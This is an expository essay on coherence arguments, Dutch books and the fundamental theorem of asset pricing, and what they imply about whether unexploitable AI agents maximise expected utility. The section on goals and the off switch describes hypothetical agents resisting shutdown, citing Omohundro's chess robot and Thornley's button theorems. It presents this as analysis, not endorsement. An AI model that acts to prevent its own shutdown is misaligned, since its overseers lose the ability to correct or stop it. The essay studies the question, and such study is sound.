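# What infinite-dimensional no-arbitrage theory implies for claims that coherent agents cannot be exploited

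## The claim that unexploitable agents must maximise expected utility

According to coherence arguments, an agent that cannot be exploited must act as if it gave each outcome a probability and a value, and chose whatever had the highest average value. The reasoning is that if an agent's beliefs or preferences conflict, someone can offer it a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that together leave it worse off by its own standards. Philosophers and statisticians have made such arguments since the 1920s, mostly about how a rational person ought to think. Writers on AI safety use them to predict the behaviour of machines that have not yet been built, because they expect a sufficiently capable machine not to leave itself open to such losses.

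Mathematical finance contains an inference of the same form. In a market, exploitation means arbitrage, a trade that costs nothing, never loses money, and makes money in some possible outcome. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing links the absence of arbitrage to the existence of a probability under which every traded bet has an expected gain of zero. Since about 1980, mathematicians have worked out how this theorem changes when a market has infinitely many outcomes, bets or trading dates. Their results bear on how much we can infer about an agent from its being unexploitable.

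### From exploitation to expected utility

Take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet has an expected monetary value of £3. The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from this bet and then changes both ingredients. Utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, replace the money. Credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, replace the known chances. Write Cr(s) for the credence that the world is in state s, and U(s, a) for the utility of what happens if the agent takes act a in that state. The expected utility of the act is then

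EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a),

summed over all states s. An expected-utility maximiser always picks an act for which this number is highest. The machine need not compute the sum anywhere. The claim is only that its choices match those of an agent that did.

A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derives this formula from an agent's preferences. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states it for a finite set of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over those outcomes, and the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out preference cycles. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. Independence requires that an agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a gamble between A and some lottery C to a gamble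 between B and C at the same odds. If all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected u, and u is unique up to a change of zero point and scale.

The risk of exploitation is the reason given for expecting that theorem's axioms to hold, although the theorem itself does not concern trades or losses. In a March 2008 talk to AI researchers, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or else be vulnerable to exploitation. He defines a system as exploited if it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". Yudkowsky (2017) gives the fullest defence of Omohundro's claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, using the term dominated strategies for plans that are strictly worse, by the agent's own standards, than an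 available alternative.

Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So advanced AI will be representable as maximising expected utility.

Bales, who rejects the argument, splits the first premise into four, one exploitation argument for each axiom. Bales also adds a premise that defenders tend to leave unstated, that knowing a machine maximises expected utility would help predict what it will do. Critics have disputed each of these steps, and some deny that exploitation gives an agent any reason to have complete preferences.

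### Pumping money out of a preference cycle

The simplest support for the first premise is the money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a version with fruit. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay one cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and ten dollars. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince, a second cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It is back to an apple and has lost three cents. After 333 rounds of these trades, it has the apple and one cent.

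Each swap was reasonable given the agent's preferences. The problem was the combination of the three preferences, and any consistent ranking of the fruits would have removed it. The pump gives no reason to choose one consistent ranking over another, as Yudkowsky points out about a similar case involving pizza toppings.

Being able to rank fruits consistently does not show that an agent must multiply utilities by probabilities. For that step Yudkowsky uses the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a million dollars for certain to a 90% chance of five million. The same people often prefer a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million, although the second pair of gambles is just the first pair played only if a coin lands tails. Suppose a switch selects between the gambles and is initially set to the million, and the agent knows it will play only if the coin lands tails. Before the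 toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the five million. If the coin lands tails, the agent now faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back. It has lost one penny if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and it could have avoided either loss by leaving the switch alone. The preferences that make this possible violate independence.

Yudkowsky describes these demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, rather than as theorems. For the rigorous version, he cites the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or does strictly worse than a rule that does.

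### Prices, sure loss and arbitrage

Whereas money pumps exploit an agent's preferences, a Dutch book exploits its beliefs through the prices at which it will bet. A bet assigns a payoff to each outcome. For example, a ticket on heads pays one dollar if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. An agent's price for a bet is the amount at which it will either buy or sell it. If the agent buys a bet X at price p, its net gain in outcome ω is X(ω) − p, and if it sells, its net gain is p − X(ω). The net gain from several bets in a given outcome is the sum of the net gains from each.

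In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. Suppose it will buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar on heads for 60 cents, and one that pays a dollar on tails for 70 cents. A bettor can sell it both for $1.30. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 30 cents however the coin lands. If the prices were instead 40 and 50 cents, the bettor could buy both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collect a dollar. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices sum to exactly one dollar.

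*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which proposes Dutch books as a training signal for language models, restates a known result that the most a bettor can be sure of winning, with a total stake of one ticket, equals the distance from the agent's prices to the nearest prices that admit no Dutch book. In the coin example, the nearest such prices are 45 and 55 cents, each 15 cents away from the agent's. The bettor wins exactly 15 cents by trading half a ticket of each kind.

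Bettors can also exploit how an agent updates its valuations. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a procedure whose present valuation of a payoff differs from the valuation it expects to have after updating. A bettor can offer it a series of contracts, each fair by its valuation at the time, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two underlying predictive distributions give the same event. If the procedure can never lose more than it owns, the bettor can take at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the procedure's starting wealth, which is a fifth when D is 0.25.

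All of this assumes an agent that buys and sells any quantity at a single price. Yudkowsky grants that real bookmakers would be foolish to do so, since a better-informed customer would choose which side to take. His essay uses the market-maker as shorthand for a longer story about an agent that merely prefers more apples to fewer.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined coherence as freedom from sure loss. Prices are coherent if no finite combination of bets at those prices loses at least some fixed positive amount in every outcome. Requiring a fixed amount makes no difference when there are finitely many outcomes, because the smallest of the losses is such an amount. With infinitely many outcomes, an agent could lose a cent in the first, half a cent in the second, a third of a cent in the third and so on. It would lose in every outcome, but there would be no positive amount it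 was sure to lose.

An agent can be open to arbitrage without being open to a Dutch book. Suppose the coin might also land on its edge, and the agent prices heads at 50 cents, tails at 50 cents and edge at zero. These prices are coherent because they add up to a dollar, so no combination of bets makes the agent lose in every outcome. But a bettor can get a ticket for free that pays a dollar if the coin lands on its edge. The bettor cannot lose and might gain, so this is an arbitrage if landing on the edge counts as possible. In finance, a reference probability fixes which events count as impossible. "Unexploitable" is therefore a weaker requirement when it means free of Dutch books than when it means free of arbitrage.

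### Why a machine might avoid exploitation

The second premise is a prediction about engineering and competition. Omohundro describes three sources of pressure against exploitable agents. Adversaries in an economy look for an agent's irrationalities and take its money, and rival species do something similar in evolution. Both kinds of competition punish only weaknesses that a competitor has already found, whereas a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for all its possible vulnerabilities and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. Bales restates the case with less weight on self-modification, predicting that developers will work hard to make systems competent, that they will keep the capable ones and drop the rest, and that AI will help to build its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all of this favours less exploitable systems.

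According to AI Impacts, the pressure can work on a system from within only if the system can detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to matter, the system treats the loss as a reason to change, and it can alter its own preferences. Yudkowsky claims only that a powerful machine will look coherent to people. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so the machine may still go in circles somewhere, but in ways too subtle for people to notice.

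Researchers have started to test how closely language models' choices fit expected utility theory. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that preference cycles become rarer as models grow, falling below 1% in the largest, and that a single utility function describes larger models' choices more accurately. The studies surveyed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) have more mixed results. One study from 2026 found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but markedly fewer when the models reasoned longer before answering.

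### Goals and the off switch

The first inference people have drawn from expected-utility maximisation is that the machine will be goal-directed, meaning that it will steer the world towards some outcomes consistently and across many situations. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a version of this inference against the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Shah argues that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, for instance one that ranks the exact history that occurred above every other, so even a robot twitching on the floor counts as a utility maximiser. The reply, in AI Impacts' summary, is that a system that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a preference for some peculiar sequence of swaps. It will then pursue roughly the same goals as before,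 with less waste. AI Impacts leaves open how strong this pressure is.

The second inference concerns shutdown. Omohundro asks the audience to imagine a robot that only wants to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so being turned off scores very low and the robot will try to prevent it. Philosophers call a goal instrumentally convergent if it is useful for a wide range of final goals, not only playing chess, and staying in operation is the standard example. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the idea and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. In a footnote, Tarsney mentions the argument from sure losses as one possible justification for that assumption, but doubts that it works.

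*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a more precise result on shutdown. It considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, spend effort to make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Thornley's conditions overlap with expected-utility theory but fall short of the full theory. They include transitivity, planning by working backwards from later choices, and indifference to tampering with the button, apart from its consequences. An agent that meets these conditions and prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to prevent the press. Thornley's theorems suggest that such agents will often interfere with the button even when they have to give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the theorem but replies that substantial further assumptions are needed to show that a machine would resist shutdown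 while causing a catastrophe.

### Adding up infinitely many probabilities

The coin's prices had to sum to one dollar because heads and tails exclude each other and one of them must happen. The general rule is finite additivity: the probability of a union of finitely many exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Textbooks usually demand more. Under countable additivity the same holds for every infinite sequence of exclusive events, so that

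P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

A lottery over all the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … can satisfy finite additivity without satisfying countable additivity. If 1 has probability ½, 2 has ¼, 3 has ⅛ and so on, the infinite sum is 1 and both rules hold. If every number is equally likely, however, no number can have a positive probability. Even at one in a million each, the first two million numbers would have a total probability of 2. Each number must therefore have probability zero, and the infinite sum of these probabilities is zero. Countable additivity fails because some number must come up, so the whole set has probability 1.

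A probability that is finitely but not countably additive can give every finite set of whole numbers probability zero, the even numbers ½ and the multiples of ten 1/10. Mathematicians can prove that some such probability is defined on all sets of whole numbers, though nobody can write one down explicitly. An agent with these beliefs would give away any ticket that pays a dollar if a particular number comes up. If it gave away a ticket on every number, it would lose a dollar whichever number came up, although no finite batch of tickets guarantees a loss. Whether this counts as exploitation is disputed.

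Much of the AI literature excludes such cases by assumption. Levine and Tarsney assume finitely many outcomes. Bales assumes finitely many outcomes for each gamble and considers only finite sequences of decisions. Even so, continuity, one of the four axioms, depends on infinity. *Revealed Rationality* notes that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options, and the closest thing to an exploitation argument for continuity requires an infinite series of ever-smaller risks. In Bales's version, an agent that violates the axiom will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some bad outcome, and will pay the same amount to avoid a 1% chance, a 0.1% chance, or any smaller chance, but it never faces a guaranteed loss.

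An agent that nobody can exploit is supposed to have probabilities, a utility function and a price for every bet. Which of these conclusions still hold when there are infinitely many outcomes, or infinitely many bets to combine?

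## The theorem for finitely many outcomes

With finitely many outcomes, a set of prices is free of arbitrage exactly when some probability distribution gives every outcome a positive chance and every traded bet an expected gain of zero. This is the finite form of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Its proof is short and mostly geometric, but it relies on two facts about finite-dimensional space that do not carry over to infinitely many outcomes.

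Suppose there are n possible outcomes ω₁, …, ωₙ. A bet is then a list of n numbers, its net gain in each outcome. The market offers bets X₁, …, X_d, and a trader can take any amount of each, on either side. If the amounts are a₁, …, a_d, the trader's total gain in outcome ω is a₁X₁(ω) + … + a_dX_d(ω). Let K be the set of all the total gains a trader can put together in this way. Everything in K costs nothing, because a net gain already has the price subtracted. An arbitrage is a member of K that is negative in no outcome and positive in at least one. The theorem states that K contains no arbitrage if and only if there are positive numbers q₁, …, qₙ, summing to 1, such that

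q₁X(ω₁) + q₂X(ω₂) + … + qₙX(ωₙ) = 0

for every traded bet X. The numbers q₁, …, qₙ form a pricing measure. If X comes from buying an asset at price s, the equation makes s the asset's expected payoff under q. (With a positive interest rate, the price is the expected payoff divided by one plus the rate. The examples here mostly ignore interest.)

This statement uses no reference probability. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, stresses that the finite theorem does not need one, since every listed outcome counts as possible and the probability is a result of the argument.

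### Separating the free trades from the gains

One direction of the theorem is that if a pricing measure q exists, K contains no arbitrage. Every member of K has an expected gain of zero under q, because expectations add. An arbitrage never loses, and q gives positive probability to the outcomes in which it wins, so its expected gain would be positive and it cannot belong to K.

For the other direction, treat each list of gains as a point in n-dimensional space. K is then a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. Let T be the set of points whose coordinates are all at least zero and sum to 1. With three outcomes, T is a triangle whose corners are the three tickets that each pay one dollar in a single outcome. If K contained an arbitrage, dividing it by the sum of its gains would give a point in both K and T. So if there is no arbitrage, K and T do not meet.

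1. Choose a point k in K and a point t in T that are as close together as possible. Such a pair exists because T is compact, which in finite dimensions just means closed and bounded, and K is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Since K and T do not meet, the distance between k and t is positive.
2. Let v be the arrow from k to t. It is at right angles to K, since otherwise sliding k along K would shorten it. In symbols, v·x = 0 for every x in K, where v·x stands for v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ.
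3. No point s of T has a smaller value of v·s than t does, since otherwise moving from t towards s would shorten the arrow. And v·t = v·(k + v) = v·v, which is positive.
4. Apply step 3 to the corners of T. At the corner for outcome j, v·s is just vⱼ, so every coordinate of v is positive. Dividing v by the sum of its coordinates gives the pricing measure q.

Step 1 relies on finite dimension. In an infinite-dimensional space, K need not be closed and T need not be compact, so the two sets can come as close as we like without meeting. There would then be no shortest arrow, which the remaining steps need. *No Arbitrage*, a survey of the economist David Kreps's work by the mathematician Walter Schachermayer, describes the separation as straightforward but not trivial even in the finite case.

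A weaker version of the theorem covers Dutch books. If we rule out only the trades that gain in every outcome, K only has to avoid the points whose coordinates are all positive. The same kind of argument produces a probability, but some of its entries may be zero. The prices for the coin that might land on its edge fit only the probability (½, ½, 0), which is why they were coherent but open to arbitrage.

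### A share with three possible payoffs

Take a market with three outcomes and two assets. A bond costs $1 and pays $1 whatever happens. A share also costs $1, and pays $2 in the first outcome, $1 in the second and nothing in the third. A pricing measure has to satisfy

2q₁ + q₂ = 1 and q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 1,

so q₁ and q₃ must be equal. Any common value between 0 and ½ will do, with the rest going to q₂. The probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both fit. The construction in the proof happens to give (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but only because it uses ordinary distance, which has no economic meaning here.

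Suppose someone introduces a ticket that pays $1 in the first outcome and nothing otherwise. It can have any price strictly between 0 and 50 cents without creating an arbitrage. If it costs 60 cents, a trader can sell one and buy half a share for 50 cents. The half share pays $1, 50 cents or nothing, which covers the ticket in every case, so the trade is a Dutch book with a profit of 10 cents, 60 cents or 10 cents. At exactly 50 cents, the same trade gains 50 cents in the second outcome and breaks even in the other two, which makes it an arbitrage but not a Dutch book. A free ticket is also an arbitrage.

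De Finetti's general rule for such cases, which Maggis restates in modern terms, is that the coherent prices for a new bet form an interval. Its lower end is the highest price of any combination of existing assets that never pays more than the new bet, and its upper end is the lowest price of any combination that never pays less. For the ticket, the ends are 0 and 50 cents, and both are coherent prices even though both allow an arbitrage.

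If the ticket trades at 25 cents, the only remaining pricing measure is (¼, ½, ¼), which determines the price of every other bet on the three outcomes. In general, the pricing measure is unique when the market is complete, meaning that traders can reproduce every possible payoff by combining the bets on offer. But an agent could avoid exploitation equally well by pricing the ticket at 10 or 40 cents. An agent that has priced only the bond and the share is committed only to keeping the probability of the first outcome below one half.

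### From bookmakers to option prices

The Dutch book argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to de Finetti, whose 1931 paper describes a bookmaker who must accept any bet on given events, on either side, at the same odds. De Finetti chose this set-up because a single bet might reveal a person's love or fear of risk instead of their confidence in the event. A bookmaker who must accept every bet has less scope to let attitudes to risk affect the odds. The result is that prices for bets on events are coherent exactly when they form a finitely additive probability. De Finetti's paper is discursive and in Italian, and Maggis, who found no reader-friendly complete proof in the literature, supplies one.

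The proof of additivity generalises the trade against the mispriced coin. Let A and B be exclusive events. If a ticket on "A or B" costs more than a ticket on A plus a ticket on B, a bettor sells the bookmaker the first ticket and buys the other two. If it costs less, the bettor does the reverse.

Some writers credit de Finetti with the finance theorem. Maggis quotes the claim that it is de Finetti's result "with discounting thrown in", but shows that coherence is significantly weaker than no arbitrage. The version with strictly positive probabilities came from Abner Shimony and John Kemeny, logicians in the tradition of Ramsey, de Finetti and Rudolf Carnap. According to Schachermayer's survey *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, they showed for finitely many states that a family of bets offers no riskless profit (a chance of winning with no chance of losing) if and only if some probability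 prices all the bets.

Researchers in finance reached the theorem by a different route. In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton worked out a price for options, which are contracts whose payoff depends on a share's later price. They argued that a trader can reproduce the option's payoff by buying and selling the share, so any other price would allow an arbitrage. The option's expected payoff under a suitably altered probability gives the same price. Stephen Ross was the first to ask systematically why the two methods agree, and he answered with a separation argument. Schachermayer points out in his survey that Ross's argument could not guarantee that the probability was strictly positive, even with finitely many outcomes.

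Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska closed that gap in 1981 for markets with finitely many outcomes and trading dates. With several dates, a trader's purchases may depend on what has happened so far, and the pricing measure must make each asset's current price equal to its expected price at the next date, given the information available. Prices with this property form a martingale, so the measure is called a martingale measure. K now contains the total gains from all trading strategies, but it is still a flat set in a finite-dimensional space, so the geometry does not change.

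*Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms 2006) brings the theorem back to degrees of belief. It begins with a fruit market that involves no probabilities. Today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader can sell one orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples, and have $1 left. Even if apples are worth only $1 tomorrow, selling one pays for the orange, and the other is further profit. Today's prices rule out such trades only if the list of them is a weighted sum of tomorrow's possible lists, with no negative weights.

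Skyrms then replaces the fruit with tickets on propositions. If tomorrow everyone learns which propositions are true, each ticket will be worth a dollar or nothing, and today's prices have to be additive. If people can also trade tickets on what tomorrow's probabilities will be, today's probability for a proposition has to equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Both conclusions require the bets to be settled at some point, so the ordinary Dutch book argument does not apply to a proposition whose truth nobody will ever learn.

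### The theorem as a missing step

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that the finite theorem fills a gap in the usual case for expected utility. Money pump arguments support having a consistent ranking of outcomes when there is no uncertainty. Dutch book arguments show that if an agent values gambles by a weighted sum over outcomes, the weights should obey the laws of probability. Neither gives a reason to use a weighted sum. Wentworth argues that the theorem provides one, because an agent that does not value assets by such a sum is open to arbitrage.

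Wentworth's proof counts unknowns and equations. With N assets and M outcomes, finding an arbitrage means choosing N amounts that satisfy M + 1 equations, one for each outcome and one for the cost, while finding weights means choosing M weights that satisfy N equations, one for each asset's price. Systems of equations generally have a solution when there are at least as many unknowns as equations. So there should be weights if M is at least N, and an arbitrage if N is at least M + 1, which covers every case. Wentworth notes that equations can overlap, which takes more linear algebra to handle, and that the weights might be negative, for which he uses the standard Dutch book argument.

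Negative weights cause the trouble. Suppose the bond and share are the same as before, except that the share costs $3. With two assets and three outcomes, counting equations and unknowns suggests that weights exist, and (2, −1, 0) does satisfy both equations. But the share never pays more than $2, so anyone who sells it for $3 makes at least a dollar. The standard Dutch book argument would exploit the negative weight by trading a ticket on the second outcome alone, but no such ticket is for sale, and no combination of the bond and the share reproduces one.

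Conversely, a solution with a negative weight doesn't show that the agent is exploitable, because there may be another solution whose weights are all positive. With the share back at $1, for example, the weights (1, −1, 1) satisfy the equations even though these prices allow no arbitrage.

Once the overlapping equations are dealt with, the count proves that prices are weighted sums of payoffs whenever any two combinations with identical payoffs cost the same. Proving that the weights are positive requires the separation argument, because the condition of never losing involves inequalities and the count covers only equations. The short proof is therefore faulty, but the theorem is still true, and so is Wentworth's "either-or".

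I think the larger difficulty is one the separation argument cannot fix.

 

The theorem assumes that an agent will trade any quantity at a fixed price and that its prices for separate bets add up. Doubling a bet therefore doubles its price, so the weighted sum is partly assumed from the start. These assumptions exclude someone who would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a coin lands heads, but not $50,000 for a hundred thousand such tickets. The theorem also gives a weighted sum of money, or of whatever the bets pay out, whereas expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities. The theorem would give a sum of utilities only if the agent traded in units of its own utility at fixed prices, and assuming that comes close to assuming that the agent already maximises expected utility.

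### Prices that are not beliefs

Wentworth reads each probability distribution that fits an agent's prices as a different prior, or possible set of starting beliefs. But the price an agent puts on a ticket that pays a dollar if an outcome occurs depends both on how likely it thinks the outcome is and on how much it would value a dollar if that outcome occurred. *When Fair Betting Odds are not Degrees of Belief*, which appeared online in 2023, is mainly about whether fair odds also measure belief.

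An example with two currencies, due to Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, shows how the two come apart. An agent considers three states equally likely and will pay a third of a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar in any one of them. Suppose a euro will be worth $1.10 in the first state, $1.20 in the second and $1.30 in the third. To this agent, a ticket that pays one euro in the first state is worth a third of $1.10 today, and the tickets for the other two states are worth a third of $1.20 and a third of $1.30. All three together guarantee a euro, so a certain euro is worth the total, $1.20. Dividing each ticket's value by $1.20 gives its price in euros:

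| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a euro | $1.10 | $1.20 | $1.30 |
| Price of a one-dollar ticket, in dollars | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Price of a one-euro ticket, in euros | 0.306 | 0.333 | 0.361 |

Both rows of prices add up to 1, and neither allows an arbitrage. They describe the same agent with the same willingness to trade, but an observer who saw only the euro prices would conclude that the agent thought the third state more likely than the first. The theorem doesn't determine which currency's prices reflect the agent's real beliefs, and with infinitely many states a change of unit can cause further problems.

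Something similar can happen in real markets. Hanke, Poulsen and Weissensteiner (2019) point out in *Numeraire Dependence in Risk-Neutral Probabilities of Event Outcomes* that elections and referendums can move exchange rates, and that the probabilities that fit market prices then differ between currencies. For most events outside finance, these probabilities are the same in every currency.

Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, give a formula for the mixture. Let p(ω) be the agent's belief in outcome ω, w(ω) its wealth in that outcome and u′ its marginal utility, the value to it of one more dollar. Its prices for small bets then reveal

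q(ω) = p(ω) u′(w(ω)) / Σ p(s) u′(w(s)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes s. Finance calls these risk-neutral probabilities, because an agent that really believed them and did not mind risk would quote the same prices.

In one of their examples, a share costs $20 and will be worth $36 in a good state and $12 in a bad one, and the interest rate is 8%. The pricing measure must satisfy 36q + 12(1 − q) = 20 × 1.08, which gives the good state a probability of 0.4. An investor who believes the chance is 0.5 finds the share attractive and, with the example's utility function, does best by buying 3.38 shares. The investor is then better off in the good state, so an extra dollar there is worth only two thirds as much as in the bad state. Weighting the investor's equal probabilities 2 to 3 gives the good state 0.4, so the investor's prices now match the market's. Someone who believed the chance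 was 0.4 and did not mind risk would quote the same price.

If people can trade bets on every outcome, they keep trading until their risk-neutral probabilities agree, even if their beliefs still differ. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler called this result "startling and unreasonable". Nau and McCardle are less troubled, since the mixture of beliefs and stakes in these probabilities is enough to describe how people trade. The mixture matters more to someone who wants to know what a machine believes, because the machine's betting prices alone will not separate its beliefs from its stakes.

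### No arbitrage in place of preference axioms

Nau and McCardle want to base decision theory on no arbitrage rather than on axioms about preferences. They object above all to completeness, since there is much evidence that people cannot rank every pair of options. By contrast, an observer can detect an arbitrage by taking the money. In their version of the theorem, an agent declares some small gambles acceptable and is willing to take any combination of them. No combination loses the agent money in every state if and only if some probability distribution gives every acceptable gamble an expected value of at least zero. The agent may have a lower price for buying than for selling, in which case a range of distributions fits. If its preferences are complete, only one does.

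They defend the assumption that gambles add up by keeping the stakes small. A bet of a few cents barely changes a person's wealth, so it should not affect what they would pay for the next one. This argument allows for an agent that dislikes large risks, provided its preferences change smoothly with its wealth, but it limits the conclusion to small bets around the agent's current position.

Much of the case concerns markets, where the no-arbitrage requirement applies to everyone's trades combined. Each trader has a range of probabilities that fit the trades they accept, and the market is free of arbitrage exactly when the ranges all share at least one point. They may share only one point even if every range is wide, so a market can have precise probabilities when none of its members do. A similar argument covers the exchange of goods. If nobody can extract money from a group by combining trades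 its members accept, there are prices at which each member appears to be maximising utility, even if their preferences are incomplete or intransitive.

Nau and McCardle write that "Bayesians are made, not born", because people pick up rules of thumb that protect them from arbitrageurs and come to look as if they were optimising. Omohundro relies on the same competitive pressure in his argument about machines, but concludes that they will behave as expected-utility maximisers in all their choices. Nau and McCardle's theorems support the narrower claim that an agent's publicly accepted trades will fit some probability and some set of marginal utilities.

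Their approach requires money and someone to trade with. They accept that the market they describe does not exist for many decisions and most games. They reply that players who cannot even imagine such a market are unlikely to know one another's probabilities and utilities as precisely as game theory usually assumes. That is a fair point against conventional game theory, but it gives an agent with no trading partners little reason to have precise probabilities. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, still builds the theory of individual choice, games and asset prices on no arbitrage, and calls the separation theorem the place "where the numbers come from". Nau also concedes that being rational in a complex and changing world takes more than being consistent.

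Nau and McCardle expect most markets to leave a range of probabilities open, partly because people's preferences have gaps. The sets of possible states that come up in practice are also so large, and often infinite-dimensional, that no market could keep enough separate bets trading to cover them.

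## Why the theorem fails when infinitely many bets are available

The theorem can fail when bettors have infinitely many separate bets available, either because the market lists infinitely many assets or because trading has no last date. Infinitely many outcomes alone do not break it. Dalang, Morton and Willinger (1990) proved it in *Equivalent martingale measures and no-arbitrage in stochastic securities market models* for markets with any number of outcomes, provided there are finitely many assets and trading dates.

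### Infinitely many outcomes, finitely many assets

If a share can end the year at any price, each exact price usually has probability zero, so we can no longer require a pricing measure to give every outcome a positive probability. Instead, we use the reference probability to define which events count as possible. An arbitrage becomes a trade that costs nothing, has probability zero of losing and has a positive probability of gaining. A pricing measure must be equivalent to the reference probability, meaning that both give probability zero to the same events. With these definitions, the theorem still holds that there is no arbitrage exactly when a pricing measure exists. It also covers assets whose payoffs are so spread out that they have no finite average under the reference probability.

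The number of outcomes does not matter because a trader with d assets to choose from still only picks d numbers. This is easiest to see in a proof for a single trading period by Coelho (2026), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4*, which the proof assistant Lean has checked. Let Y be the list of the assets' net gains and θ the list of amounts the trader holds, so that the total gain is θ·Y. Coelho looks for the holdings that minimise

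f(θ) = E[log(1 + e^(θ·Y))],

where E is the average under the reference probability. (If the averages do not exist, the proof first scales the payoffs down.) The logarithm is close to zero when the trader loses heavily and close to the gain itself when the trader gains heavily. If there is no arbitrage, every holding that has any effect gains with positive probability, because otherwise the opposite holding would be an arbitrage. So f rises without limit as the trader scales up any such holding, and it has a lowest point somewhere. The slope there is zero, which works out as

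E[σ(θ·Y) Y] = 0, where σ(u) = eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ).

Because σ lies strictly between 0 and 1, multiplying the reference probability by σ(θ·Y) and rescaling the result to total 1 gives an equivalent pricing measure.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.4, and a bet gains $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The lowest point is at θ = log 1.5, or about 0.41, where σ is 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. The new weights are equal, at 0.4 × 0.6 for heads and 0.6 × 0.4 for tails, so the pricing measure gives heads and tails probability 0.5 each.

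The proof uses finite dimension to show that f has a lowest point. In each direction, f grows at some positive rate, and the proof needs a positive lower bound on these rates. With finitely many assets, the possible directions form a closed and bounded set, so there is a slowest rate and it is positive. With infinitely many assets, the rates can approach zero along an infinite sequence of holdings, leaving no positive lower bound.

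The proof is harder with several trading dates, because a trader's purchases may depend on the history so far, and there may be infinitely many histories. After any one history, though, the trader again picks only d numbers. Dalang and colleagues find suitable weights for each date and history and multiply them together. The hard part is choosing weights for all the histories at once in a way that probability theory can handle. Coelho's library checks the multiplication but assumes that this choice is possible.

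Schachermayer (1992), in *A Hilbert Space Proof of the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, gives a more elementary proof for several dates. The proof shows that, without arbitrage, the set of payoffs traders can achieve, including by throwing money away, is closed. This means that if a sequence of achievable payoffs converges, its limit is also achievable. K was also closed in the finite proof, where this followed automatically from finite dimension.

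### Trades that close in on a free ticket

Schachermayer also gives a simple market in which the theorem fails. A positive whole number is drawn at random, and under the reference probability, 1 has a chance of ½, 2 a chance of ¼, 3 a chance of ⅛ and so on. For every positive whole number j, there is a bet that gains $1 if j is drawn and loses $1 if j + 1 is drawn. A bettor can combine finitely many of these bets, in any amounts and on either side.

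These bets allow no arbitrage. Each one adds a dollar in one of two consecutive outcomes, j and j + 1, and removes a dollar in the other, so the gains of any finite combination sum to zero over all outcomes. A combination that never loses money therefore never makes any. But a pricing measure would have to give j and j + 1 the same probability for every j. All the whole numbers would then be equally likely, which is impossible under a countably additive probability.

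Suppose a bettor takes one unit of the bet on 1 against 2, two thirds of a unit of the bet on 2 against 3, and one third of a unit of the bet on 3 against 4. The combination gains $1 if the number is 1 and loses a third of a dollar if it is 2, 3 or 4. With a hundred bets, scaled down in equal steps, the bettor gains $1 on the number 1, loses one cent on each of the numbers from 2 to 101, and breaks even on the rest. With N bets, the loss on each of the numbers from 2 to N + 1 is 1/N dollars.

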